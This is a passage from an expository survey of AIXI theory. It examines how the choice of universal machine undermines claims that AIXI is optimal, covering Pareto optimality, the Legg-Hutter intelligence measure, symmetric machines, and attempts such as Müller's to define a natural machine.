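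The outcome depends on whether the designer or the teacher chooses last. Similarly, a rigged predictor works only if its designer knows the data beforehand. AIXI's designer needs to know much less. He has to predict when the learning phase will end, but not any of its percepts.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to act well on a history produced by another policy, such as a teacher's, even if AIXI would act well on it. AIQI learns how much reward followed each action while the teacher was in charge. If an action brought little reward only because the teacher acted poorly afterwards, AIQI would underrate it.

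Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, has no fixed end to its learning phase. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so, and otherwise maximizes reward according to its own beliefs. If its effective horizon is bounded, its priors have finite entropy and the mentor's policy is among its hypotheses, then in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help tends to zero. A designer can't defeat this by postponing the punishments to a known date, because the mentor may return at any time. In a simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, the theorem guarantees only that Mentee will do as well as the mentor, so if the mentor never pulls the better arm, Mentee's prior may still keep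 it from learning that arm's reward.

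## Which claims that AIXI is optimal survive a change of machine?

AIXI can act badly because of its machine, with or without a teacher. Yet Hutter's main claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* was that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Of the three results that seemed to support him, only AIXI's Pareto optimality holds on every machine, and every other policy is Pareto optimal too. AIXI is sure to get the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence only if the measure uses AIXI's own machine. A theorem on "self-optimising" policies seemed to show that AIXI eventually does as well as any general agent can, but the theorem doesn't apply to a class of environments as large as AIXI's.

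### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI has this property on every machine. Every environment has positive weight in ξ, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher value in ξ, which is impossible because AIXI is defined to maximize that value.

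Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, even one that presses the same button forever. Let π be any policy and σ a rival that does better than π in some environment. The proof constructs another environment in which σ does worse:

1. Since π and σ have different values somewhere, there is a history h, consistent with both, after which they take different actions while rewards still count. Let k be the step at which this happens.
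2. The new environment μ begins by repeating the percepts in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one that π prescribes, μ gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. After any other action it gives 0 at every step from then on.
3. Before step k, π and σ act alike and receive the same rewards. From step k onward π receives 1 per step and σ receives nothing. The value of π in μ is therefore higher by Γ_k/Γ₁, the share of the discount weight that remains at step k.
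4. A program for μ only has to store the percepts in h and one action. So μ belongs to the class even if no program can compute π.

Any rival policy that does better than π in one environment therefore does worse in another, so π is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" because π does better than the rival there.

In the earlier bandit, the left arm gives a reward of 0.3 and the right arm 0.9. Let π always pull the left arm, and let σ pull the left arm twice and the right arm from then on. With γ = 0.9, π has a value of 0.3 in this bandit and σ has 0.786. The buddy environment gives a reward of 0.3 on each of the first two pulls. It then gives 1 forever if the third pull is on the left arm, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment, π has a value of 0.867 and σ has 0.057.

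The buddy environment may be very improbable, but Pareto optimality doesn't depend on how probable an environment is. It is therefore independent of the choice of machine, but also useless for distinguishing AIXI from a policy that never learns.

Every policy can still be Pareto optimal in a smaller class of environments. Leike and Hutter note that the buddy environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of such processes. The class has to be much narrower before Pareto optimality excludes any policy. One example is the class of two-armed bandits in which each arm has its own fixed reward. There, "always pull the left arm" is not Pareto optimal, because a policy that starts with the left arm and switches to the right if the left gives nothing never does worse, and does better whenever only the right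 arm gives a reward.

### A measure of intelligence derived from AIXI

A more useful standard has to take the weights into account. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They represent the goals by rewards and add up a policy's values in all environments, giving simple environments more weight:

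Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

Legg and Hutter include only computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so they need no discounting. Leike and Hutter use AIXI's full class of environments and a discount function, and they allow any universal prior. The score of π is then V(π, ξ), its value in the universal mixture.

*Universal Intelligence* ranks a few agents to show that the measure is sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learning program scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. It records which actions have brought reward after which observations, then takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Versions that have a longer memory or plan two steps ahead generally score higher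 still.

No policy scores 0 or 1, because the class contains both hell and a "heaven" that gives a reward of 1 forever, and both have positive weight. AIXI has the highest score, and a version of AIXI that minimises expected reward has the lowest. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since reversing the rewards turns one task into the other.

Earlier, Hutter had proved that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal". This means that for every rival σ,

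Σ w_ν · [V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)] ≥ 0

where w_ν is the weight of environment ν. The policy may do worse than a rival in some environments, as long as its weighted gains elsewhere make up for the losses. Splitting the sum in two gives V(π, ξ) ≥ V(σ, ξ) for every σ. So π has the highest value in ξ, which makes it Bayes-optimal, and this value is also its Legg-Hutter score. Balanced Pareto optimality, Bayes optimality and maximal intelligence are therefore the same property. AIXI has it by definition. (The definition of AIXI requires slightly more, because AIXI must also act optimally after histories that it would never produce itself.)

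Legg and Hutter's measure also derives from AIXI. Hutter first used AIXI's equations to define an order in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high in all circumstances. He and Legg later derived their measure from this order, and they say openly that the connection is no coincidence. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that AIXI is intelligent, unless there are separate reasons to trust the measure. Hutter thought there were. He described his order as having no parameters except the horizon, and believed that it ranked policies reliably. But the order depends on ξ, so each machine gives its own order.

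### AIXI at the bottom of the scale

Leike and Hutter derive three corollaries for the case where the agent and the measure use different machines. The first is that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, though none reaches it exactly. A policy can get close by copying AIXI's actions for the first k steps, after which it can do anything. As in the imitation corollary, 44 steps are enough to come within 0.01 if γ = 0.9. If there are two possible percepts, a table of these actions has about 18 trillion entries. Nobody knows how to fill it in, but the correct table exists and is finite, so some program contains it. The same argument works for any other policy, including the twin that minimises reward.

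According to the first corollary, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, for example within 0.01 of it, on a measure that uses another machine's mixture, ξ.

1. By the argument about tables, some computable policy π scores within 0.005 of the minimum.
2. By the imitation corollary, there is a dogmatic mixture ξ′ with which AIXI's value differs from π's by less than 0.005 in every environment.
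3. ξ is itself an environment, and a policy's value in it is its score. So the AIXI with mixture ξ′ scores within 0.01 of the minimum.

The machine behind ξ′ may be very complicated, since it may have to contain the whole table. The second corollary needs only a simple machine. It leaves AIXI as it is and rigs the measure instead. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment that leads to hell if the agent's first action is a and to heaven otherwise. By the mixing lemma,

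ξ′ = 0.99 · ν + 0.01 · ξ

is a universal mixture. AIXI takes action a first, so its score on the new measure is

0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · V(AIXI, ξ) ≤ 0.01

Any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99 · 1 = 0.99. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin scores at least 0.495, almost fifty times as much as AIXI.

This measure now depends almost entirely on a single action, and every deterministic policy scores either at most 0.01 or at least 0.99. Producing such a mixture takes only a seven-bit prefix on the new machine. The designer doesn't need to know what AIXI does first. If there are two actions, he can build one machine for each, on which starting with that action leads to a low score. AIXI will then score at most 0.01 on one of the two machines.

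According to the third corollary, any computable policy can score as close as one likes to the maximum on some machine. The imitation corollary gives, for example, a mixture ξ′ for which AIXI's value is within 0.01 of the policy's in every environment. One of these environments is ξ′ itself, where AIXI has the highest score, so the policy scores within 0.01 of the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy.

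The maximum value under the dogmatic prior may be low, because the prior leaves the chosen policy's value unchanged and lowers the values of other policies. If doing nothing has a value of 0.2 on the old machine, it also has a value of 0.2 on the new one, and no other policy has a value above 0.21. One can also raise the value of doing nothing to at least 0.99 by giving a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is 1 for as long as the agent does nothing and 0 forever after it does something.

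Legg and Hutter knew that no program can compute their measure, and they defended it by comparing it with the definition of a random infinite sequence, which no test can fully check either. Roughly, a sequence is random if there is a constant c such that no program can shorten any of its opening segments by more than c bits. Changing the machine changes only c, so a sequence that is random on one machine is random on all of them. Legg-Hutter intelligence lacks this invariance, because the same AIXI can have the highest score on one machine and a score of at most 0.01 on another.

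### Self-optimisation

A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward over the first m steps tends to the best possible average as m grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class. The mixture's weights only have to be positive, so the choice of machine doesn't affect the long-run average reward in such a class.

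The theorem's conclusion is about an agent whose mixture contains only environments from the class in question, such as bandits. AIXI's mixture isn't restricted in this way, so AIXI can get stuck on a bandit's worse arm. *Universal Intelligence* nevertheless summarises the theorem as saying that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever "this is at all possible for a general agent", and lists bandits and prediction problems among the examples.

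The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because, as Leike and Hutter note, AIXI's class admits no self-optimising policies. The earlier pair of worlds, where heaven and hell switch doors, shows this. Whatever probability a policy gives to the left door, it falls short of the best average by at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds.

Hutter's theorem about loss, which gave the exception for ergodic processes, measures value from the agent's current position instead. Its condition does not hold for AIXI's class, because AIXI would then be asymptotically optimal, which Orseau's theorem rules out.

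The following table compares the notions of optimality for AIXI's class of environments.

| Notion | What it requires of a policy | Which policies have it | Does it depend on the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value in the actual environment | In general, only an agent that knew the environment in advance could be sure of it | No |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | All policies | No |
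| Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence (also Bayes optimality and balanced Pareto optimality) | The highest weighted average of values | AIXI on its own machine; every computable policy comes close on some machine | Yes |
| Self-optimisation | An average reward that tends to the best possible one in every environment | None, because of traps | No |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | A loss that tends to zero with probability 1 | No deterministic policy, so not AIXI; Inq under geometric discounting | No |
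| Asymptotic optimality in mean | An expected loss that tends to zero | Thompson sampling, but not AIXI | No |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | An average loss that tends to zero with probability 1 | BayesExp if the horizon grows slowly enough, but not AIXI | No |

AIXI is guaranteed only two of these properties: Pareto optimality, which every policy has, and maximal intelligence when measured on its own machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on a subjective choice.

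### Hibbard's objection

Six years before Leike and Hutter's paper, Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that a machine can reduce the measure to a test of one environment. For any environment μ and any ε greater than 0, he constructs a machine on which every policy π has a score between

V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε

On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces μ, so μ has a weight of 1/2. Programs that begin with eight zeros run an ordinary machine on the remaining bits, and all other programs run forever without producing anything. The ordinary environments therefore have a total weight of less than 0.01. Using more zeros gives a smaller ε.

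Suppose μ is chess, in which Deep Blue has a value of 0.9 and the simple learning program has a value of 0.1. Deep Blue then scores at least 0.45 and the learning program scores less than 0.06, which reverses their ranking in *Universal Intelligence*.

Hibbard says that Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, and had discussed limiting the machine's complexity. His result shows that the machine must be restricted in some way to keep the measure from favoring particular environments. He suggested basing the machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world.

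Even on an ordinary machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Hibbard worried that a few lucky early actions in simple environments could therefore give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one couldn't make up in difficult environments.

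He also questioned whether simple environments should count more at all, since the programs in an intelligence test are problems for the agent to solve, and longer programs pose harder problems, even though shorter programs are better explanations of what an agent has seen. Legg and Hutter had distinguished complexity from difficulty, because an extremely complex environment can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They give simple environments more weight so that the measure rewards agents for preferring simple explanations.

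A measure of intelligence must favor some environments over others to distinguish between agents, so treating all environments alike does not avoid the choice of weights. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) shows this for a version of the measure that uses environments with finitely many states. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, and none of them ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. Learning is then useless because the past contains no information about the future. Hibbard presents this as a "no free lunch" result, a name taken from a family of theorems that no method is better than any other on average over all problems.

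### A practical test on one machine

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose a machine and built a working test on it, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their machine runs a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols.

The test generates BF programs at random and uses each as an environment. A program reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The agent's score is its average result over all the programs. Longer programs automatically count less because a random generator is less likely to produce them, so the test never has to calculate complexities. An older test from 1998, the C-test, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one that was 15 symbols long.

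Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness allow 1,000 computing steps for each exchange with the agent and discard programs that exceed this limit. About 90 per cent of programs stay within it. Legg and Veness also discard programs that lack either a read or a write instruction. An extra instruction produces random symbols, so that environments can involve chance.

They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 programs in each test except those of the slowest agent. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

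1. Random chooses its actions at random and scores 0.
2. Freq keeps track of the average reward for each action and ignores all observations.
3. Q(0) is a simple form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the other agents kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

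Legg and Veness tested how much the machine mattered by changing the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20. They also lengthened the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computing limit. The results stayed qualitatively the same, although the agents took longer to learn when there were more actions and observations.

Legg and Veness offer these results as a partial reply to Hibbard. They accept that problematic machines exist, but had expected a fairly simple and natural one to give sensible results, and BF was the first and only machine they tried. They rightly call this a single data point, since all their variants are still BF. They expect that a machine resembling Lisp would favor environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favor logical rules. The experiment suggests that one doesn't choose a rigged machine by accident,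 but it can't show how much the ranking would change on a very different, equally reasonable machine.

They also claim that AIXI would score highly whichever machine is used, if agents can first practice on sample environments. Practice would help against the rigged measure in the second corollary if each trial starts afresh. An AIXI on an ordinary machine would repeatedly see its first action lead to hell, and could learn to choose another. But practice might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because it may never try a different action.

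### Symmetric machines

In AIQ, the first bit of each program determines whether the program's rewards are negated. The test runs each program both ways, so any reward an agent gets by luck in one version becomes an equal punishment in the other, and Random therefore scores 0. The corresponding score on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose a symmetric prior that gives a random policy this score.

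*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) develops this into a general theory, with rewards between −1 and 1. Each environment has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped, and a machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. Any universal machine can be made symmetric with one extra bit. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the program as usual. If it is 1, the machine reverses the sign of every reward in the history the program receives and in the program's output.

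On a symmetric machine, every policy that ignores rewards scores 0. Such a policy acts the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, so its results in the two have opposite signs. The machine gives both environments equal weight, so the results cancel. Two years earlier, Alexander had doubted that anyone would prove a nontrivial, uncontrived structural property of the Legg-Hutter measure. This result is nontrivial, but it holds only for machines chosen to have the symmetry.

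Symmetry rules out the rigged measure of the second corollary. If an environment sends the agent to hell for taking action a first, its mirror image sends it to heaven for the same action. AIXI chooses its first action before it has received any reward, so the two cancel. But the designer can rig a symmetric machine in another way. Consider an environment with two actions and two steps:

- The first action brings a reward of 0.1, whichever it is.
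- Repeating that action at the second step brings −0.9, and switching to the other brings 0.9.

In the mirror-image environment, the first action brings −0.1, repeating it brings 0.9 and switching brings −0.9. An agent that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a punishment receives −0.8 in total in the first environment and −1 in the second. An agent that does the opposite receives 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If each environment has a weight of 0.495 and an ordinary symmetric mixture has the remaining 0.01, the first agent scores about −0.89 and the second about 0.89.

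Symmetry fixes the score of an agent that ignores rewards, but not the ranking of other agents. Alexander and Hutter show that no program could determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative, using a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score. They present symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what properties a universal machine should have.

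### Declaring the machine

Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the measure's sensitivity to the machine, which Hibbard objects to, could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, one could build a specialised test of chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which environments related to chess have the shortest programs.

Once someone specifies the machine, every policy has a definite score and any two can be compared. AIQ works this way, and its users can inspect the machine and judge whether it favors the right environments. Leike and Hutter likewise regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard notes that AIXI has the maximum possible intelligence if it and the measure use the same machine.

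This defense preserves the measure but gives up Hutter's claim that his order of intelligence has no free parameters apart from the horizon. The question of which of two agents is more intelligent may have no answer until someone names a machine. Anyone who proposes a machine also has to give reasons for choosing it, because the machine on which AIXI scores at most 0.01 is easy to declare too.

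## Is there a natural machine that would settle the matter?

The machines that make AIXI behave badly look contrived. One has a pointless policy built into it, and another scrambles the agent's actions for exactly the agent's lifetime. The obvious remedy is to require a natural machine. This needs a definition of "natural" that excludes the bad machines without simply listing them. Rathmanner and Hutter conceded in 2011 that no rigorous definition existed, but there are several proposals for choosing a machine.

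### Machines that emulate one another at random

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive a probability for every universal machine from the machines alone. He starts with an ordinary machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, for which that machine almost certainly has no short program. A second machine prints s if its program is "0", and if its program begins with 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. Both machines are universal, but the ordinary one gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while the second gives it more than 1/2.

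Müller suggests that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. The second machine can emulate the ordinary one by putting a single 1 in front of each program, but the ordinary machine needs all million bits of s to emulate the second.

He turned this idea into a random walk. Once a machine C has read a first bit, say a 1, it treats the rest of its input as some machine D would, where D(y) = C(1y) for every string y. If C is universal, at least one of the two possible first bits leads to a universal machine. The walk moves to that machine, or picks between the two with probability 1/2 each if both are universal, and then repeats the step with the next bit. In the example, the walk can go from the second machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but returning requires about a million particular bits in a row.

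In the long run, such a walk should spend most of its time at machines that are easy to reach. A stationary distribution assigns each machine a probability such that another step of the walk leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the ordinary one to the contrived one with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.5. The flows in the two directions must balance, so the contrived machine would get a probability of 0.001/0.501, about 0.2 per cent. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these probabilities, would give the same prior whichever machine the walk started from.

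### Why no such distribution exists

No stationary distribution exists when all universal machines are included. Müller's first proof constructs an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The walk passes from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, and from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so the walk has at least that chance of following the chain forever and never returning to M₁. Since every universal machine can reach every other, one such chain is enough to rule out a stationary distribution. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

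His second proof doesn't need a peculiar chain. Let σ be a computable rule that relabels outputs one for one, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. Applying σ to everything a machine C prints gives another machine, σC. If C turns into D after reading a certain bit, σC turns into σD after reading the same bit.

1. Suppose that a stationary distribution exists. Because every universal machine can reach every other, there can be only one.
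2. Relabelling all the machines at once leaves the network of steps and probabilities exactly as it was. It must therefore leave the distribution unchanged too, so C and σC have the same probability.
3. There are infinitely many such rules, and each turns C into a different machine, since a universal machine can print every string. Infinitely many machines therefore share C's probability.
4. If that probability were positive, the total would be infinite, so it must be zero. This holds for every C, and probabilities that are all zero can't add up to 1.

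Müller interprets the relabelling as a change of names, since someone has to choose which string describes which object. If one laboratory writes 0 for a lamp that is off and another writes 1, neither choice is more correct under the theory of computation. Swapping 0 and 1 changes program lengths only slightly, but σ can also swap a short string with a string of a million random bits.

From this he argues that every other attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must also fail, because it will leave at least this ambiguity. He calls this the main result of his work. The argument concerns what a definition can draw on, and it is less conclusive than the theorem about the walk. Someone can reject it by holding that certain labels are the right ones, but then the labels determine which machine is natural.

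A relabelling can change an environment drastically for AIXI. If the percepts consist only of a reward of 0 or 1, exchanging the two turns an environment that always gives 1 into one that always gives 0. Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines neutralise this exchange by giving every environment the same weight as its mirror image. The same method can't neutralise every relabelling, because infinitely many versions of an environment would have to share its weight equally, which is the obstacle in step 4.

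### Changing the walk, or the class of machines

Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, looked for a better walk. One of them noted that Müller's version penalises machines that are hard to emulate, but not machines that are bad at emulating others. The later machines in the virus chain are very bad at emulating others, and M₄₀, for example, needs forty 0s before it runs an ordinary program. Some natural changes to the probabilities of the steps defeat the virus.

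However, a draft from the workshop extends the negative result to every such change, provided that the new probabilities treat relabelled machines alike and every possible step keeps a positive probability. The walk then always has some chance of never returning. One response was that treating relabelled machines alike is too strong a requirement, since the world shouldn't be expected to look the same from a needlessly complicated machine. But dropping the requirement brings back the question of which machines are needlessly complicated.

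Another idea was to consider only machines that print nothing, which relabelling can't change. This also fails if machines that behave alike on all short inputs must have similar probabilities, because infinitely many machines are close to any given one. We don't know whether the idea could work without that requirement. The requirement is questionable, because a small but intricate change to a simple machine ought to make it much less probable.

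Müller found smaller classes of machines for which the walk does have a stationary distribution. In his example, the class is defined by a universal machine V and a short string such as 0110, and it contains only machines that restart as V whenever that string occurs in their input. With 0110, the next four bits return the walk to V with a probability of at least 1/16 from any machine in the class. This guarantees a stationary distribution, which gives V a probability of at least 1/16.

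Whoever chose V thus made sure that V would do well. Also, relabelling the outputs of all the machines in such a class produces another class that works equally well, so Müller concludes that no class can be the natural one.

Even within a suitable class, he can prove only a weak bound on the probabilities. If C can emulate D with k extra bits, then D has at least 2^(−k) times the probability of C. The three-bit dogmatic machine can emulate the ordinary machine it contains with three extra bits. If the same bound holds for machines that respond to actions, the ordinary machine has at least an eighth of the dogmatic machine's probability, so the dogmatic machine could still be up to eight times as probable.

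### Short translations in both directions

A more modest proposal is to accept any machine that isn't too far from the ordinary ones. Rathmanner and Hutter assumed that reasonable machines have short interpreters for one another, which excludes a machine with a trillion bits of data hidden inside it. For each of his three bad priors, Leike's thesis gives upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters between the original machine U and the bad machine U′ built from it.

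| Prior | Extra bits to run U's programs on U′ | Extra bits to run U′'s programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel prior | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

K(U) appears in every row because an interpreter for U′ has to contain a description of the machine that U′ runs inside itself.

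The indifference prior requires long translations in only one direction. For a lifetime of a million steps, U's programs need a million extra bits to run on U′. Translating the other way requires specifying the lifetime, but the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down, plus a few to mark where it ends. A limit of, say, 10,000 extra bits for translation would therefore exclude this machine, but it would still allow the machine with a single scrambling bit, and that one bit is enough to make the agent indifferent between the two doors.

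If the policy is simple, translating between U and the dogmatic prior's machine takes few bits in both directions. With ε = 1/8, the first direction takes three bits. In the other direction, "always press the same button" and the number 1/8 both have short descriptions, so nearly all of the bits come from describing U and from the constant. Interpreters between everyday programming languages usually take thousands of bits, so a limit on interpreter length that admits a few ordinary languages will admit this machine too.

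A much stricter limit wouldn't help. With one opening bit instead of three, the machine needs one extra bit to run each of U's programs. The threshold is then 1/2, and AIXI values any departure from the policy at no more than 0.5. If the left arm of a bandit pays 0.6 and the right arm 0.9, AIXI will stay with the left arm once its estimate has settled.

The limit does exclude dogmatic machines for complicated policies, leaving only those for simple ones, such as doing nothing. In the proof that an AIXI can score close to the minimum of the Legg-Hutter measure, the policy may be a table with 18 trillion entries, and U may need enormous resources to run a machine that contains such a table.

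If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Gödel prior's machine produces the same output as U, so the true translation overhead is 0 in both directions and the table's second bound is higher than necessary. The defect that stops AIXItl lies only in the machine's description, so translation overhead can't reveal it.

### Bits on which machine?

The table has another difficulty because K(π), K(m) and the constants are themselves program lengths, which must be measured on some machine. Calling U′ a bad machine a short distance from a good machine U already assumes that U is good.

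Müller's relabelling shows that comparing how easily machines emulate one another does not end this regress. If U can emulate another machine V with k extra bits, then σU can emulate σV with the same k bits. Suppose we relabel the outputs of every language that programmers regard as ordinary, using a rule that swaps a short string with a string of a million random bits. Translating between two relabelled languages takes the same number of extra bits as translating between the two originals, so a complete table of these numbers for each family would not let us identify the ordinary one.

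Comparing an original machine with its relabelled version doesn't help either. Exchanging two strings twice restores them, so any program that makes U emulate σU also makes σU emulate U, and the two machines are equally hard for each other to emulate. The contrived machine in Müller's opening example was easier to detect because emulation was much harder in one direction than in the other.

Averaging the priors of many machines, with less weight for machines that take longer to describe, does not avoid the choice, because the length of a description also depends on a machine. If a program can list the machines and their weights, the average is again a weighted sum over all environments, so by Wood and colleagues' theorem it is the prior of a particular universal machine.

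### The smallest machine

One could choose the smallest universal machine, since a machine with very few parts has little room for a hidden string or a complicated policy. But the size of a Turing machine can be measured in several ways. The smallest known universal ones include a machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, one with 2 states and 18 symbols, and others in between. Counting the entries in the table of rules doesn't single one out, because 6 states with 4 symbols and 4 states with 6 symbols both give 24.

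Very small machines also tend to need their input encoded in a roundabout way. If the encoding turns every bit of another machine's program into several bits, the translation adds a number of bits that grows with the length of the program, and the invariance theorem no longer holds.

Minimal programming languages avoid this problem. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, for example, clearly doesn't have a trillion bits of information hidden in it. Its programs are strings of bits built from only three constructions: defining a function, applying one function to another, and referring to a variable. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes little more than 200 bits.

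But small biases remain, and AIXI can be sensitive to a single bit. In binary lambda calculus, a function that takes two inputs and returns the first usually stands for 0, and one that returns the second stands for 1. Their codes are 0000110 and 000010, so a 0 takes seven bits and a 1 takes six. The opposite convention would be just as valid, and it would make 0 the shorter of the two.

In the two-door example, suppose the programs for the generous and barren environments differ only in this one function. Under the usual convention, the generous environment's program is one bit shorter, which gives it a weight of 2/3. With γ = 0.9, the right door is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, more than the left door's 0.5, so the agent goes right. Under the opposite convention, which makes the language no larger or smaller, the right door is worth 0.3 and the agent goes left.

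### Are random bits a privileged starting point?

Universal priors defined by coin tosses all use a fair coin. The fair coin gives programs of equal length the same weight, which fits the principle of indifference (possibilities are treated alike when there is no reason to prefer one). It also gives shorter programs more weight, which fits Ockham's razor. Solomonoff appealed to both principles in 1964. So even if the choice of machine is arbitrary, the random bits might seem to be a neutral part of the definition.

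Sterkenburg (2017) shows in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that the fair coin isn't needed. Suppose the machine's program comes from a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3. The program 00 then has weight 4/9, 11 has weight 1/9, and 1 has weight 1/3. Programs of equal length no longer have equal weight, and a two-bit program can outweigh a one-bit program.

Nevertheless, the priors that the biased coin produces, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the ones that the fair coin produces. The same is true of any other source of random bits, provided that a program can compute its probabilities and no single infinite sequence has a positive probability. (For some sources, one has to leave out machines with a code word that the source would never produce.)

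The proof resembles the construction of a machine from a set of weights. A prior from the biased coin is a weighted sum in which each machine's weight is the probability that the coin produces its code word. A new machine can have, for each machine in the list, a set of code words whose total probability under a fair coin equals that weight. The bits after the code word are now fair too, so Sterkenburg replaces each machine in the list with one that produces the same output probabilities from fair bits as the old machine did from biased bits. An extra step ensures that the new machine is universal.

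Replacing the fair coin with a biased one changes the prior that a fixed machine U produces, but some other universal machine V produces that same new prior from a fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that this undermines the appeals to indifference and to Ockham's razor, insofar as they rest on the fair coin. Requiring a fair coin without also fixing the machine excludes no universal prior, not even a dogmatic one.

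Sterkenburg also rejects Hutter's argument that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal because they never fall below a fixed fraction of any other weights that a program can approximate from below. He proves that every universal prior can be written with weights that have this property, and calls the optimality "meaningless". His proof uses the fact that the mixture with weights 2^(−K) is one of the candidates in any universal prior. If it has weight w, one can divide w among the mixture's members so that each receives at least w · 2^(−K).

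These theorems concern sequences without actions, but the sharing also works for AIXI's environments. With ε = 1/8, the original mixture makes up one eighth of the dogmatic prior. If that mixture had weights 2^(−K), every environment keeps at least an eighth of its weight, so the dogmatic prior passes Hutter's test.

Universality excludes some priors. For example, no universal machine gives every string of up to ten bits exactly the probability that fair coin tosses would, because some of its programs stop printing before the tenth bit. But restrictions of this kind don't exclude dogmatic priors.

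### Agreeing on a machine

If mathematics can't single out a machine, people might still agree on one. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) propose a shared reference machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out. They accept that simplicity depends on the description language, and add that one can interpret any prior as a preference for simplicity by using a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest descriptions.

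One of their examples concerns functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. Someone observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to predict f(0). f(x) = x fits and predicts 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits and predicts 9. Most people prefer the first, but each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. In a language with the second function built in, the first would need the longer formula.

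Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. Their machine has an extra tape, called an oracle, that holds all the information the observer already has. A program can then refer to this information instead of containing it. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but someone with a copy at hand can point to it with a few words. The tape can also hold interpreters for the observer's favorite languages, so a program that uses one needs only enough extra bits to give its address on the tape.

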